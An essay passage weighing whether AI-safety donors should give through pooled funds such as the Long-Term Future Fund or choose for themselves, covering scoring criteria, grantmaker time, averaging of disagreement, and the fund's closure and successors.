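The LTFF's critics doubt that its judgements were as professional as they looked. One of them had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, then led an AI advocacy group that the LTFF and other funders declined to fund. Those competitions gave programmes up to eight points for providing as many apartments as they had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever was harder to measure, and the organisers published the results. The LTFF also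 scored each application, but it had no written criteria for the scores.

The critic argued that grantmakers without written criteria tend to fund whatever feels familiar. Most AI safety grantmakers come from research, which could explain why they support so much research and so little political advocacy. The critic's group had received a standard rejection from the LTFF that gave no reasons, so it couldn't tell what to improve.

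One of the fund's managers replied that the LTFF deliberately used people with different principles, so it had no universal criteria to publish. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would do things just to earn points, such as arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The critic responded that the fund could also score the quality of the meetings, and let grantmakers overrule the total score if they explained why.

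A scoring system works well for apartments because everyone agrees that a homelessness programme should house people. The critic accepted that AI governance provides very little comparable feedback, so it is hard to know whether a scoring system measures the right thing. *Some things I noticed* describes a team that puts numbers on its options whenever possible, but warns that most people's estimates are much worse than their intuition. Still, writing down the reasons for a decision takes little effort, and Giving What We Can had also found the fund's records weak.

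The charge is a good reason to want better funds, but not a reason to give alone. Few people who give $5,000 have written criteria either, and their friends probably influence them more than colleagues influence a fund manager.

### Hours for each dollar

Individuals can at least spend longer on each dollar. In *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, Carl Shulman estimated that Open Philanthropy gave away well over $1,000 per hour of staff time in 2016, even counting staff who didn't make grants. Its programme officers each allocated several thousand dollars an hour. Somebody who spends five hours deciding where to give $2,000 allocates only $400 an hour.

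But donors spend most of those hours repeating work that others have done. If a hundred donors each give $5,000 and spend ten hours choosing, they spend 1,000 hours on $500,000. That would fund about 13 grants of the LTFF's average size, so a fund could spend 75 hours on each without using more time than the donors. It could also use what it learned from one application to judge the next.

Shulman raised a similar difficulty himself. If a new donor's research is good, an existing foundation could hire the researcher or read the results. He answered that hiring takes up managers' time, that researchers in another city may hear about different projects, and that a donor may not fully share the foundation's aims.

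The LTFF did run short of time. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Its chair, Asya Bergal, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that its grants rose from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. Bergal thought the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable as it grew, but had no particular reason to think its choices had become worse.

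How grantmakers use their hours may matter more than how many they have. *Some things I noticed* compares two ways they can add value. One is to find a project ten times as good as the funding bar and get it $1 million, which adds $9 million of value. The other is to correctly approve a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as the bar, or reject one that is half as good, which adds $500,000. The first adds 18 times as much. The LTFF spent much of its time sorting applications, which is closer to the second. An individual who hears about an exceptional project before anyone else can therefore add more value in one conversation than a fund adds in weeks of sorting applications, but most individuals never hear about such a project.

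### Do pooled funds average away disagreement?

If a thousand people with different views on AI all give to one fund, only its managers' views affect the grants. Linch accepted that grantmakers who coordinate closely are more likely to make the same mistakes, and that a network of independent funders might catch unusual projects that one group would overlook.

Suppose a funder has a 30% chance of missing a good project. If three funders judge it independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they all follow the same advice, it stays at 30%. (This is the helpful side of the unilateralist's curse.)

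Averaging can have a similar effect inside a fund. With a threshold of 2.9, a project that three managers each score at +3 gets through, while one with scores of +5, +1 and +1 doesn't, although the second is the kind that might turn out to be extraordinary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the LTFF tried to correct for this by leaning towards funding a project if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. In one case, the lead manager strongly supported a $99,330 grant for websites that help newcomers find their way around AI safety, but two others weren't convinced, so the managers put it to a vote and it passed.

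They also sometimes funded ideas they disagreed with. Habryka had never been very excited about Alex Turner's approach to alignment, but recommended $220,000 for another year of it because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka expected. He counted the fund's support for Turner among the best grants it had made in recent years. A small donor who gave only to research they already believed in would have missed this grant.

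These are good replies to the claim that funds only support what everybody agrees on, but they don't help a donor whose views none of the managers share. One answer in *What kinds of grants tend to be most controversial among fund managers?* was that managers disagree more about certain kinds of governance work, outreach and forecasting, where the path from the grant to any benefit is less direct. Donors with well-founded opinions on those subjects have more reason to choose for themselves than donors who want to support technical research.

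The LTFF also depended on Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, for about 45% of its money in 2022, even though it had many small donors. To reduce this dependence, Open Philanthropy then offered to add $2 for every $1 from small donors over six months, up to $3.5 million. Open Philanthropy might have given the fund some of this matching money anyway, as an ordinary grant.

### Whom to trust now

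The LTFF's managers closed it partly because they had other work that seemed more valuable. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), written by a departing manager, also describes trouble with the fund's legal host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many of the grants that most excited the manager were to individuals or companies, or touched on policy. These grants took a lot of time and created legal and reputational risks for the Centre, and the manager had begun to avoid some of them. So a donor who gave to the fund to support unusual projects was partly relying on the Centre's lawyers to accept them.

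The managers chose not to hand the LTFF's name to a new team because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. They are directing about $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million to existing applicants and other projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million is being used to start the Transformative AI Fund.

The new fund accepts gifts of any size and typically makes grants of less than $150,000. It argues that people giving alone tend to find the most visible projects, which often need the money least, but acknowledges that some well-connected donors may do better than it can. It has promised its first report before the end of the year and asks donors to judge it by its reports. Until there are results, donors have to judge it mainly by its staff.

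Lightcone Commons lets funders use more of their own judgment. Each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one, so two funders with opposite opinions can use the same applications and background research without agreeing on a single ranking. It normally charges 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. Someone bringing $50,000 would pay $2,500, which is cheap if it replaces a few weeks of research. Someone with $5,000 has too little to take part alone.

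That donor could also hand the decision to one person. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy considered letting someone else direct his personal donations, preferably a person who shared his values but thought differently enough to notice opportunities he would miss. A small donor who has followed a researcher's work for years may know more about that researcher's judgement than about any fund's. The donor should still ask the researcher to check with the funds before paying for anything.
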